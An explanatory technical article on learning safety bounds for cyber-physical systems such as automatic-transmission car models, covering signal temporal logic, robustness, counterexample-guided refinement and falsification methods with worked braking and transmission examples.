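# Refining a learned safety envelope by searching for violations

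## What a learned safety envelope is and what it means to falsify it

A learned safety envelope is a bound, fitted to data, that should contain everything a machine does, everything its surroundings may do to it, or only those states in which it counts as safe. Engineers use such bounds for cars, aircraft, robots and other physical systems controlled by software. The first version of a bound is often wrong because data never cover everything that can happen. To falsify a bound is to find a case that violates it. In refinement by falsification, a learning program fits a bound, a search program called a falsifier looks for a violation, and the learning program uses any violation to correct the bound. This repeats until the falsifier finds no violation.

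The system under test is the controller together with the machine or simulation it acts on, for example gearbox software plus a simulated car. One run of the system yields a trace, the record of its signals over time, such as speed and engine revolutions during thirty seconds of driving. The learner usually starts from a template, a statement with a fixed form and unspecified numbers ("the speed never exceeds p"), and fills in the numbers to get a candidate ("the speed never exceeds 120"). A counterexample is a trace, or sometimes a single state, that violates the candidate, such as the trace of a run in which the car reaches 121.

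### Three kinds of envelope

A car's top speed is an everyday example of a bound on a system's own outputs. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulated car with a four-speed automatic gearbox. It starts with a handwritten requirement that the car never drives faster than 120 miles per hour and the engine never exceeds 4,500 revolutions per minute. A simulation violated both limits. Knowing this is less useful to an engineer than knowing how fast the model can actually go, which a learned bound gives if it is tight. A bound of 500 miles per hour would be true but too loose to be useful. A bound is tight if making it stricter by a stated small amount, such as one mile per hour, would cause some recorded trace to violate it.

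Other envelopes bound what the environment may do. Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, give the example of two cars approaching an intersection at right angles from equal distances. For illustration, suppose both cars are 50 metres away, the intersection is 10 metres wide, and the controller drives its own car at a steady 12 metres per second. That car clears the intersection after 60/12 = 5 seconds. If the other car always stays below 10 metres per second, it cannot have covered its 50 metres by then, so the two cannot collide. In general, with distance d, width w and own speed v, the other car's speed u has to satisfy d/u > (d + w)/v. (The inequality printed in the paper has u and v swapped, which doesn't match its description in words.) The argument assumes only a limit on the other car's speed, so it needs no model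 of how the other driver behaves.

Such a bound is an assumption, so the falsifier tests it indirectly by searching for a run in which the environment stays within the bound but the system still violates its requirement. Suppose the learned bound allows the other car to travel at up to 15 metres per second, but no driver on that road ever exceeds 9. The falsifier will soon find a crash in which both cars arrive together at 12 metres per second. This counterexample is spurious because the assumption permits a speed that never occurs on the real road. To reduce the number of such cases, Chen and colleagues let the bound vary with the situation. They learn a function of the current state and a candidate response from the environment, and they treat the response as possible when the function is zero or more.

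The remaining kind of envelope is a region of states from which the system can stay safe. For a car following another vehicle, whether a state is in that region depends on speed as well as the gap. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018) models a car of 1,462 kilograms that can brake with at most about 11,480 newtons, a deceleration of 7.9 metres per second squared. Ignoring drag, it needs roughly 40 metres to stop from 25 metres per second. If it is travelling at that speed 30 metres behind a stationary car, it has not yet collided, but no controller can prevent the crash, so the state lies outside the envelope.

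Chou and colleagues call a region a controlled invariant set if, from every state in it, the controller has at least one action that keeps the next state inside, whatever the disturbance. A counterexample is a state inside the candidate region where no such action exists. *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* (2019) describes a learner that conjectures a set of states and a teacher, with knowledge of the system, that checks the conjecture. A region of this kind can also be described by a barrier certificate. This is a function of the state whose sign separates safe from unsafe states and whose value never crosses zero during a run. At run time, a supervisor can use the region to override the ordinary controller only when its next action might take the system outside.

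### Why the bounds come from data

For a system's own outputs, the usual reason is that nobody has written the requirement down in a usable form. Jin and colleagues, two of whom worked at Toyota, report encountering automotive requirements such as "better fuel-efficiency" and "resistance to turbulence", which no program can check a trace against. Systems built on old code often have no stated requirements, and after years of changes hardly anyone but the original developers understands the code.

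Accurately modeling the environment, such as other drivers, would take a lot of data and a model class expressive enough to capture it. The model would also have to account for drivers acting differently in the same situation. A cautious bound on their behavior requires much less. A program can sometimes compute a safe region of states directly. With simple linear dynamics, for example, it can approximate the largest controlled invariant set to any desired accuracy. Learning becomes attractive when the dynamics are more complicated.

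A bound learned from a system's behaviour will include the system's faults. If a gearbox flickers between two gears, a bound learned from its traces will permit flickering, and an engineer still has to read the bound and decide whether it is acceptable. Learned bounds can therefore help engineers find faults. When Jin and colleagues applied requirement mining, their term for learning output bounds, to an industrial diesel-engine model, it exposed a bug that a designer then confirmed.

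### Stating a bound in signal temporal logic

The falsifier needs the candidate in a form that a program can evaluate on a trace. The common choice is signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Maler and Nickovic introduced it in 2004, according to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). Its smallest parts are predicates, which are inequalities such as "speed ≤ 120" that hold or fail at one instant. Larger formulas join predicates with "and" and "not", and with operators that range over an interval of time. Two formulas are enough to show the idea:

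- always, from 0 to 20 s: speed ≤ 120
- eventually, from 0 to 100 s: distance to goal < 10 ft

In words, the first is "at every moment of the first 20 seconds, the speed is at most 120". The second is "at some moment within the next 100 seconds, the distance to the goal drops below 10 feet". *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) suggests the second for a vehicle that must reach a place in time. Papers write "always" as a box or a G and "eventually" as a diamond or an F.

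Operators can be nested, as in this template from Jin and colleagues: eventually, within some time, the signal falls below one value, and from that moment it stays below a second value for some further time. The two durations and two values are open parameters that the learner has to find. With numbers filled in, the template is a precise version of "the signal should settle".

A finite trace can refute an "eventually" formula only if the formula has a time limit. For example, a trace that runs for 100 seconds without coming near the goal refutes "eventually within 100 seconds". Without a limit, the event might still happen after the recording stops. Simulations always stop, so for formulas without a time limit Jin and colleagues extend each trace by holding its last value forever, and assume that the simulation ran long enough for this to be sensible.

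### Robustness: by how much a trace passes or fails

True and false give a search program little to go on. A run that peaks at 60 and a run that peaks at 119 both satisfy "speed never exceeds 120", yet the second is plainly the better place to look for a violation. Robustness, which the survey of temporal logics traces to Donzé and Maler in 2010, replaces the verdict with a number. The number is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin. A handful of rules build it up from the parts of a formula:

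| Part of the formula | Its robustness |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120, at one instant | 120 minus the speed at that instant |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| always A, over an interval | the smallest value of A in the interval |
| eventually A, over an interval | the largest value of A in the interval |

Suppose a made-up trace samples the speed every five seconds and records 0, 62, 97, 113 and 118. The margins to 120 are 120, 58, 23, 7 and 2. The robustness of an "always" statement is its smallest margin, so "speed never exceeds 120" has a robustness of 2. If the last sample were 121, the robustness would be −1 and the trace would be a counterexample. For an "eventually" statement, the robustness is the largest margin. The margins for "within 10 seconds the speed reaches 90" are −90, −28 and 7, so its robustness is 7. Joining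 the two statements with "and" gives the smaller of their robustness values, which is 2 for the original trace.

Conventions differ on how to interpret a robustness of zero. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive, while Jin and colleagues count it as satisfaction. Caution makes sense because a car at exactly 120 satisfies "speed ≤ 120" and violates "speed < 120", but the robustness is zero in both cases.

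The rule for "and" has a more practical weakness because it compares numbers in different units. A car 2 miles per hour under its speed limit and 40 revolutions per minute under its engine limit has a robustness of 2, the speed margin. But as a percentage of the limit, the engine's margin is smaller (0.9 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for the speed). Breach, the software that Jin and colleagues used, lets the user weight each predicate to compensate for the difference in scale.

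### Falsifiers and verifiers

Falsification searches for the starting state and inputs that make robustness as small as possible. Any combination that makes it negative is a counterexample. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this on a standard benchmark, again a car with an automatic transmission, and the formula "speed never exceeds 120 in the first 20 seconds". An input consists of ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, spread over 50 seconds with interpolation between them. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, so the robustness is about 0.4. Full throttle at all seven points gives a peak of 120.2 and a robustness of about −0.2.

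A falsifier that tried only the first of these inputs would have reported no violation, even though the candidate was false. In general, one violating trace permanently refutes a candidate, as long as the trace could really occur. But a search that finds no violation shows only that the inputs it tried were harmless, and infinitely many inputs remain untried.

A verifier is a program whose report of "no violation" is a proof. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of query that a learner can make about a candidate. In a counterexample query, the learner asks a falsifier for a counterexample, and the falsifier may return none even when the candidate is wrong. In a correctness query, the learner asks a verifier whether the candidate is correct, and the verifier either reliably confirms that it is or returns a counterexample.

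A falsifier guaranteed to find the smallest robustness over all permitted inputs would be a verifier, because a positive minimum means that no violation exists. For these systems, no optimiser can guarantee finding that minimum. For systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, such as a car with gears, the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Sound verifiers exist for restricted classes of system, but Jin and colleagues found that these did not scale to the controllers they cared about. They justify using a falsifier instead by arguing that a bound which survives extensive simulation is probably close to the true one. That seems reasonable as a working judgement, but how probable it is depends on how good the search was, which cannot be determined from the surviving bound itself.

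A verifier's proof applies only to the model the verifier was given. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes neural networks that a program trains on samples of a system's behaviour and that a solver then checks using full knowledge of the model. If the real machine departs from the model, the proof no longer covers it. A falsifier that runs simulations also depends on a model, but it can treat the system as a black box, without using any equations. Corso and colleagues regard such testing as often the only feasible option for large systems.

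### Where the loop comes from

Learning from counterexamples is older than learned envelopes and comes from hardware and software verification. In model checking, a program examines all the states a design can reach, which becomes impractical when there are too many. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) addresses this by checking a coarser model that merges states and allows everything the real design can do, and possibly more. If the coarse model meets the requirement, so does the design. If it does not, the program checks whether the counterexample also exists in the original design. If it does, the program reports it to the user. Otherwise, the program uses the spurious counterexample to choose which merged state to split, then tries again.

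Clarke and colleagues use a traffic light as an example. They merge green and yellow into a single state, "go", and ask whether the light always returns to red. The real light does, but the coarse model can stay in "go" forever, which is a spurious counterexample caused by the merging. The method found a subtle error in a Fujitsu circuit design of about 10,000 lines after three refinements. Two other versions of the model checker had been unable to verify the design. Clarke and colleagues credit Kurshan with an earlier procedure of the same general kind.

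Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis uses counterexamples to correct a program as it is being built. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues let a programmer write a program with holes, which a solver fills. The solver picks values that work on the few inputs collected so far. A second solver then looks for an input on which the completed program fails. If it finds one, that input joins the collection and the first solver tries again. The program with holes corresponds to the template of a safety envelope, and the collected inputs correspond to the traces.

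The second solver in that system was a verifier, but other kinds of checker also work. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, points out that the loop separates proposing from checking, so the checker can be a procedure that is incomplete but scales well, such as automated test generation. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues uses a search over simulations instead, and they class it as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. When the search finds a real trace that violates the candidate, the learner corrects the candidate. The environment bounds of Chen and colleagues are closer to the traffic light. There, a crash that no real driver would cause means that the bound admits too much, and the learner tightens it as far as the recorded behaviour allows.

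## Running the loop from first trace to final bound

Jin and colleagues' version of requirement mining is a good example of the whole loop because it has few parts. To start, the engineer needs a simulator, a range of permitted inputs and at least one recorded trace.

1. Choose a template, such as "the speed never exceeds p", and a range of values for each open parameter.
2. Fit the strongest candidate that all recorded traces satisfy, meaning one whose parameters are as strict as those traces allow.
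3. Run the falsifier on the candidate, within a fixed search budget.
4. If the falsifier finds a violating trace, add it to the recorded traces and go back to step 2.
5. If it finds none, stop and return the candidate.

The first trace can come from any ordinary input, although Jin and colleagues note that starting from extreme inputs sometimes makes the loop finish sooner. A falsifier may return several violating traces at once, and the learner adds all of them to the record. It also keeps the old traces, because otherwise it could again propose a candidate that an earlier run had refuted.

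Steps 2 and 3 are both searches. Fitting (step 2) varies the template's parameters while the traces stay fixed, and falsification (step 3) varies the system's inputs while the parameters stay fixed. Chen, Sabato and Kong (2016) point out in *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* that this separation keeps each search small. With ten input numbers and two template parameters, each with ten possible values, a joint search covers a trillion combinations, whereas the separate searches cover ten billion and one hundred. The separation also confines simulation, the slowest part of the work, to step 3, since fitting only re-reads existing traces.

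### A worked example: stopping distance

A made-up example, small enough to work by hand, is a car braking to a stop on a level road. Its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the car's speed when braking starts, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The speed can be anything up to 30 metres per second, and μ ranges from 0.3 on a slippery road to 0.9 on a dry one. The formula stands in for the simulator. The template is "the stopping distance never exceeds p", so the strongest candidate sets p to the longest distance seen so far.

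The first trace starts at 20 metres per second with friction 0.7, which gives a stopping distance of 400/(2 × 0.7 × 9.81) = 29.1 metres. The falsifier then finds a longer stop, at 28 metres per second with friction 0.5. This raises the candidate bound to 79.9 metres, and the search starts again.

| Latest trace (speed, friction) | New candidate | Share of permitted inputs that violate it |
|---|---|---|
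| 20 m/s, 0.7 | 29.1 m | 39% |
| 28 m/s, 0.5 | 79.9 m | 6% |
| 30 m/s, 0.35 | 131.1 m | 0.3% |
| 30 m/s, 0.3 | 152.9 m | none |

In the last column, all combinations of speed and friction in the permitted ranges are equally likely. The column shows that violations become harder to find in later rounds, because each correction removes the easy ones and leaves fewer inputs that violate the bound. A falsifier that tried 100 random inputs against the third candidate would find no violations about three times in four. In those cases, the loop would stop at 131.1 metres, almost 22 metres short.

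In this example 152.9 metres is certainly the true maximum, because the formula gives longer distances for higher speeds and lower friction, so the worst case is the fastest car on the slipperiest road. An engineer with a complicated simulator has no such formula and knows only that the search found no violations. The bound also depends on the permitted ranges. On ice with a friction of 0.1, which is outside the range the falsifier searched, the same car would need 459 metres.

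### Fitting a bound that is tight

Taking the longest distance is enough for a template with one ceiling. For templates in general, choosing the parameters that give the recorded traces the highest robustness goes wrong because, as Jin and colleagues explain, robustness rewards loose bounds. "The car never exceeds 200 miles per hour" has very high robustness on any ordinary trace, but the falsifier would find no violations, so the loop would end after one round with a useless bound.

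Jin and colleagues therefore require every fitted value to be tight to within a small tolerance, which the user sets separately for each parameter. Chen, Sabato and Kong express the same idea through robustness. They look for parameters whose smallest robustness over the recorded traces is positive but below a small number the user chooses, so the system only barely satisfies the requirement.

Finding tight values can take a lot of computation. A crude search that tries every point on a grid must check 100 million points if each of four parameters has 100 values. Most useful templates need far fewer checks because they are monotonic, which means that moving a parameter in one direction never makes the formula harder to satisfy. For example, a trace that never exceeds 100 miles per hour also never exceeds 150. Raising a time limit can have the opposite effect, as in "the speed stays below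 100 for the first T seconds", which gets harder to satisfy as T grows.

For a monotonic template, the learner first checks the parameter combinations in the permitted range that are easiest and hardest to satisfy. If the traces violate even the easiest combination, no setting in the range will fit them. If they satisfy even the hardest, the range is too narrow and the answer may not be tight. Otherwise, the learner adjusts one parameter at a time by binary search, halving the interval that contains the boundary.

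Suppose a recorded run peaks at 118 miles per hour, the speed bound can range from 0 to 200, and the tolerance is 1. The learner tests a bound of 100, which the trace violates, then 150 and 125, which it satisfies, then 112.5, which it violates, and so on. After eight tests the boundary lies between 117.97 and 118.75, and the learner returns 118.75. A grid search at the same tolerance would need about 200 tests. The saving grows with the number of parameters, and roughly 28 tests replace the four-parameter grid of 100 million points.

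Before relying on this, the engineer has to know that the template is monotonic, and no algorithm can decide that for every template. Simple rules based on the form of a formula settle many cases but miss some. Jin and colleagues add a check with Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. Their constraints describe a signal that satisfies the template at one parameter value and violates it at a larger one. If Z3 proves that no such signal exists, the template gets easier to satisfy as the parameter grows. A mirrored check covers the opposite direction. Each of their four sample formulas took about a tenth of a second. One was not monotonic. It required a gear change inside a five-second window with an adjustable start time, and as the window moves later, the gear change can enter it and then drop out. Their method still handles templates like this, but less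 efficiently.

### The order of the parameters

A template with two parameters usually has many tight fits. One example is "for the first T seconds, the speed is at most p", fitted to the made-up trace from the robustness example (0, 62, 97, 113 and 118 miles per hour at five-second intervals). The engineer allows a window T of at least 5 seconds and a ceiling p of at most 115 miles per hour. If the learner first lengthens the window with the ceiling at 115, it reaches 15 seconds and can then lower the ceiling to 113. If it first lowers the ceiling with the window at 5 seconds, it reaches 62 and can no longer lengthen the window. Both bounds are true of the trace and tight on its samples, and neither implies the other.

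The order therefore depends on what the engineer wants to know. In the 2013 conference version of their paper, Jin and colleagues warn that different orders "can give drastically different results". Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015), in *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, object that binary search makes this preference implicit. In their method, the engineer sets the weight of each parameter explicitly.

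### Results for the transmission model

Jin and colleagues tested the full loop on their simulated car. Their first template was "the speed is always below p and the engine speed is always below r". They ran the loop four times with this template, varying how many numbers described the driver's input and how many random inputs the falsifier used as starting points for its local search. Every run ended with the same bounds of 155.5 miles per hour and 4,857 revolutions per minute.

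| Input parameters | Random starts | Rounds | Simulations | Time falsifying | Time fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 120 | 76 s | 34 s |
| 2 | 1 | 24 | 513 | 199 s | 94 s |
| 2 | 10 | 23 | 1,482 | 535 s | 80 s |
| 4 | 10 | 35 | 2,362 | 862 s | 185 s |

Unlike with most templates, an engineer can check the answer to this one directly, because both maxima occur when the driver holds the throttle fully open. This makes it a fair test of whether the loop finds the correct answer, but an easy one, since the worst input is at the edge of the permitted range.

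Going from one input parameter to four raised the number of simulations almost twentyfold, partly because the number of starting points also rose from one to ten. Adding the second parameter with a single start multiplied the simulations by 4.3, using ten starts multiplied them by another 2.9, and going from two parameters to four multiplied them by another 1.6. The extra starts did not change the answer here, but they can matter a great deal for other templates, such as one about how long the gearbox stays in second gear.

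Chen, Sabato and Kong repeated the experiment with four search methods, averaging over 20 random starts. They obtained bounds of 155 miles per hour each time and between 4,844 and 4,857 revolutions per minute, using 255 to 380 simulations. A bound below the true maximum can still be exceeded, so the lower engine speeds suggest that some runs stopped slightly early.

Hoxha and colleagues reimplemented the loop and gave it a harder test, a detailed commercial engine model with 56 state variables. It returned limits of 149.8 miles per hour and 4,883 revolutions per minute after 2,386 simulations and about 14 hours. Their own method, which searches over inputs and template parameters together for the loosest bound that some run still violates, returned 137.1 miles per hour and 4,870 revolutions per minute after 1,000 simulations and under six hours. Their method's limits are certainly too strict,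 because a recorded run violated them. The falsifier found no run that violated the loop's limits, but one may still exist. Hoxha and colleagues also point out that the loop's fitting step gets slower as the template gains parameters, because each step of the binary search must re-evaluate the formula. On this model the loop made 5,130 robustness computations, more than two for every simulation.

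### Reaching 100 miles per hour

Jin and colleagues' second template was "the car cannot reach 100 miles per hour within T seconds while the engine speed stays below r". It combines the questions of how quickly the car can reach that speed and how low the engine speed can stay as it does.

With priority on time, the loop returned 12.20 seconds and 4,997 revolutions per minute after 3 rounds and 340 simulations. The tolerance was 0.1 seconds, so the record contains a run that reached 100 in 12.3 seconds. The engine-speed bound is uninformative because, according to the first result, the engine never exceeds 4,857. Chen, Sabato and Kong found the same 12.20 seconds paired with 5,997 revolutions per minute, also above any speed the engine reaches. Both engine speeds are probably the top of the range allowed in the fit, minus a small tolerance. Any fitted number is worth checking for this before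 it is interpreted.

The published figures disagree when engine speed has priority. The text of the 2015 paper describes the car reaching 100 in 50 seconds with the engine below 3,278 revolutions per minute, but its results table lists a bound of 3,682, after 23 rounds and 1,475 simulations. The 2013 version by Jin and colleagues lists 3,278 with one falsifier and 3,273 with another. For this template, a better search produces a lower bound, because each run that reaches 100 at a lower engine speed refutes the previous bound. If the model and the permitted inputs stayed the same, a run at about 3,280 refutes a bound of 3,682, so either the table contains a misprint or the later search stopped about 400 revolutions per minute too high, even though the model was small and its users knew it well.

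### Why more inputs cost more

The falsifier describes each input by a short list of numbers, such as throttle positions at a few fixed times, and each number adds a dimension to the search. With ten levels per number, four numbers give ten thousand possible inputs and ten numbers give ten billion. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) identifies this exponential growth, which often makes exhaustive search infeasible, as the greatest challenge for automatic verification.

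Falsifiers can handle large input spaces because they use the robustness of earlier runs to choose the next input, rather than searching exhaustively. This is why the search effort in the transmission experiment rose far more slowly than the number of possible inputs. But a falsifier that builds a statistical model of how robustness depends on the input needs more simulations to make that model accurate when the input has more dimensions, as *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) notes.

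Guiding the search makes a large difference on the newer version of the transmission benchmark, which has ten input numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that uniform random sampling failed in all ten attempts to break "speed never exceeds 120 in the first 20 seconds", under a competition protocol that allows up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The best tool in the 2025 competition succeeded every time with 4.8 simulations on average, and their own falsifier, which uses a language model to propose inputs, needed one simulation. A loop built on random sampling would have accepted the false bound in all ten attempts. The error would have been small in this case, since even full throttle only just breaks the bound.

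Describing the input with fewer numbers makes the search easier but excludes some inputs. A constant throttle is enough to find the car's top speed, but it cannot produce a sequence of accelerating, braking and accelerating again. If only such a sequence violates the candidate, the falsifier will miss it however long it runs. As a compromise, *An Active Learning Approach* starts with few control points and adds more during the search.

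### Comparing the bound with the hazard

When the loop stops, the engineer has a bound on what the system does, but must still check whether that behaviour is acceptable. This is easy to forget because a long search that ends without a violation feels like a pass. In the transmission results, the final bounds exceed the handwritten limits of 120 miles per hour and 4,500 revolutions per minute by 35.5 and 357 respectively, so the car fails its requirement even though the loop worked correctly.

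Comparing the bound with the hazard limit is more reliable for showing a violation than for showing safety. If a tight bound exceeds the limit by more than its tolerance, some recorded run has already broken the limit, however thorough the search was. If the bound lies below the limit, the margin is only as reliable as the search. Such a comparison revealed the bug in the diesel engine, when the mined settling error was larger than the designers would tolerate.

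In the stopping-distance example, suppose the car's sensors detect an obstacle at 100 metres. The final bound of 152.9 metres is correct and tight, but a car driving at 30 metres per second on the slippery road will still hit the obstacle. Raising p does not help, since p only describes the car. The engineer has to change the system or the conditions in which it may operate, and then run the loop again. With friction at 0.3, the car can stop within 100 metres only if its speed is at most 24.3 metres per second. If the controller caps the speed at 24, the new bound should settle at 97.9 metres, which leaves a margin of about two metres for reaction time, worn brakes and everything else the formula omits.

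## Building the search for violations

A weak falsifier causes a premature stop, in which the loop ends because the search missed an existing violation. To build a better one, an engineer has to decide how to write an input as a list of numbers, what quantity the search should minimise, and which optimiser to use.

### Describing an input with a few numbers

The optimiser chooses an input's values at a few fixed times, called control points, and an interpolation rule turns those values into a signal. The rule may hold each value until the next control point, which gives steps, or join the values with straight lines or a smooth curve.

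This leaves out any change in the input that is faster than the spacing of the points. If the throttle can change only every five seconds, the search never tries a one-second press of the pedal. Any statement of the final bound should therefore include the form of the inputs.

The form of the input signal can decide whether a search succeeds. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a yearly competition between falsifiers. One requirement, AT51, is that whenever the simulated car shifts into first gear, it stays there for at least 2.5 seconds. The competing tool Ψ-TaLiRo found no violation of AT51 in ten trials when it drew smooth curves through its control points. With stepped inputs, it found a violation in all ten trials, after about ten simulations on average. The stepped format also allowed more frequent changes, which may have helped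 as much as the steps did. For AT52, the same requirement for second gear, steps made the search harder. Random sampling needed 4 simulations on average when the format was free and 74 when it was stepped. Neither format is better in general, so running the falsifier with both is worthwhile.

Like *An Active Learning Approach*, *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) tries coarse signals first, arguing that simple signals solve typical falsification problems either immediately or after only small changes. This may be less true late in a refinement loop, when earlier rounds have removed the violations that simple signals can produce.

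Control points suit signals that the tester can set freely, such as a pedal position, but not a self-driving car's camera images, because each image depends on where the car is by then. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a description of the scene around the car as the input. The falsifier chooses the scene, and the simulator generates the sensor readings as the car moves through it.

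### Turning the candidate into an objective

For the candidate "the speed never exceeds p", robustness is p minus the peak speed, so a falsifier that minimises robustness searches for the run with the highest peak speed, whatever p is. When the learner raises p from 113 to 118, the robustness of every stored run rises by 5 and their order stays the same, so the next search can start from the stored runs with the highest peak speeds. With several parameters the order may change, but recomputing robustness on stored traces needs no new simulations.

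Robustness is awkward to minimise because its rules take minima and maxima. A single instant usually determines the value, so small changes to the rest of the run make no difference. The slope changes abruptly when a different instant starts to determine the value. Corso and colleagues describe smooth approximations that ease these problems, but most falsifiers use optimisers that don't need slopes.

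### Sampling, annealing and Bayesian optimisation

About 0.3 per cent of the permitted inputs violate the third candidate from the stopping-distance example, 131.1 metres. Uniform random sampling draws a speed and a friction value from their ranges, simulates the stop, checks whether it took more than 131.1 metres, and draws again. It makes no use of how close each run came to violating the candidate. If a share q of inputs violates the candidate, n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at about 0.003, the engineer needs about 1,000 simulations for a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation.

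Simulated annealing uses the robustness of the current run to decide where to go next. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, set out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Pick a random input and simulate it.
2. Change the input slightly and simulate again. If the robustness is negative, stop and return the counterexample.
3. If the robustness fell, move to the new input. If it rose by Δ, move there anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a number called the temperature.
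4. Lower the temperature and go back to step 2. After a set number of changes, start afresh from step 1, until the search budget runs out.

Suppose the search has reached 29 metres per second and friction 0.45, where the car stops in 95.3 metres and the robustness is 35.8. A small change leads to 27 metres per second and friction 0.47, where the robustness is 52.0, worse by 16.2. At a temperature of 20 the search accepts this change 44 per cent of the time, but at a temperature of 2 it accepts it only about 3 times in 10,000. Accepting worse inputs early on lets the search leave a region in which every small change raises the robustness but nothing violates the candidate. The braking example has no such regions, so a search that accepted only improvements would do just as well.

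Bayesian optimisation uses all the earlier runs to choose the next input, whereas annealing bases each move on only one. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness of untried inputs and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Suppose the model predicts 5 with an uncertainty of 1 for an input close to earlier runs, and 12 with an uncertainty of 10 for an input far from any of them. One common rule is to subtract twice the uncertainty from each prediction and simulate the input with the lowest result. Here the results are 3 and −8, so the optimiser simulates the second input next. It then adds the new run to its data, refits the model and chooses again.

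This is attractive when each simulation is slow. But the model depends on assumptions about how smoothly robustness varies, and Elimelech and colleagues note that people often choose these for ease of computation. Performance can drop sharply on requirements with many parts, where minima and maxima break the smoothness.

### Searching on a surrogate

While the Bayesian model predicts one number per input, a surrogate model predicts the system's behaviour over time, so the falsifier can search on the surrogate and use the real simulator only to check what it finds. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, start with one run on a random input. They train a neural network to predict how fast the state changes, convert the network into explicit formulas, and use a solver to find the input with the lowest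 robustness on those formulas. Then they run that input on the real system. If the run violates the requirement, the search ends. If not, the counterexample was spurious, and they add the new trace to the data and retrain the network from scratch.

Spurious counterexamples are useful here, as they were in the traffic-light example. Each one shows where the surrogate is wrong in a way that affects the requirement, so the new data go where correcting the surrogate matters most. ARIsTEO, a competition tool meant for simulators that take hours per run, follows the same cycle with a simpler surrogate. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes a variant that keeps the neural network as it is and adds a constraint to exclude the spurious counterexample from the next search. This avoids retraining but leaves the network's errors uncorrected.

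The opposite error is harder to correct. If the surrogate makes a dangerous region look safe, nothing steers the search there, so no run reveals the mistake. Kötz and colleagues note that searching on a surrogate with a conventional optimiser works only while the surrogate stays fairly close to the system.

A surrogate can also replace just the slow part of a system. Neural-network controllers can take 4 to 50 times as long to execute as simple linear ones, so Shi and colleagues replace the network with a short program made of linear controllers. On eight systems, their tool found a violation 12.8 times faster on average than Ψ-TaLiRo did.

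### Building the input during the run

All these methods choose a whole input before the simulation starts. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent chooses the input piece by piece. It reads the current state, sets the throttle and brake for the next few seconds, lets the simulation advance, and receives a reward. Over many runs, it adjusts its rule for choosing inputs to collect more reward. The learned rule responds to the current state, which can help when the right moment to brake depends on what other cars are doing.

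The robustness of a formula is generally known only when the run ends, so the agent gets little guidance along the way. One can compute upper and lower bounds on robustness for an unfinished trace. CRLFal, a newcomer to the 2026 competition, instead calculates after each step how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation, and uses that as the reward. One of its neural networks proposes inputs and a second estimates their long-term reward.

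### Language models that propose inputs

A language model can replace the optimiser. The falsifier writes a prompt containing the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the results of recent runs. The model replies with a list of numbers, the simulator runs them, and the falsifier adds the result to the next prompt. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues include the ten latest runs, with the instant that determined each run's robustness. For the near miss described earlier, the prompt states that the speed was 119.6 at 20 seconds. GLLMPro, the other newcomer to the competition, asks the language model for up to eight inputs at once. Before simulating them, it discards any that fall outside the permitted ranges or repeat an earlier test.

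Running fewer simulations does not always save time. On the transmission model, one round with Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool took between 4.4 and 81.8 seconds on average, depending on the language model. The method therefore makes most sense when the simulator is slow or expensive to run.

### Signals on different scales

Even a good optimiser fails if the objective points the wrong way. Take the requirement "the speed never exceeds 120 and the engine never exceeds 4,500 revolutions per minute", and two made-up runs:

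| | Peak speed | Peak engine speed | Margins | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 90 | 3,600 | 30 and 900 | 30 |
| Run B | 89 | 4,400 | 31 and 100 | 31 |

Run B comes within about 2 per cent of the engine limit, but the search ranks run A higher because run A has lower robustness. The engine margin has no effect until it falls below the speed margin, just before the violation, so until then the search selects only for higher speed.

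*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) measures this by rescaling signals without changing what the requirements mean. On two requirements, Breach, the tool Jin and colleagues used, went from 30 successes to 0 as the scale changed. In *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024), adding a second formula to a transmission requirement also cut successes to zero, even though the same counterexample still violated the expanded requirement.

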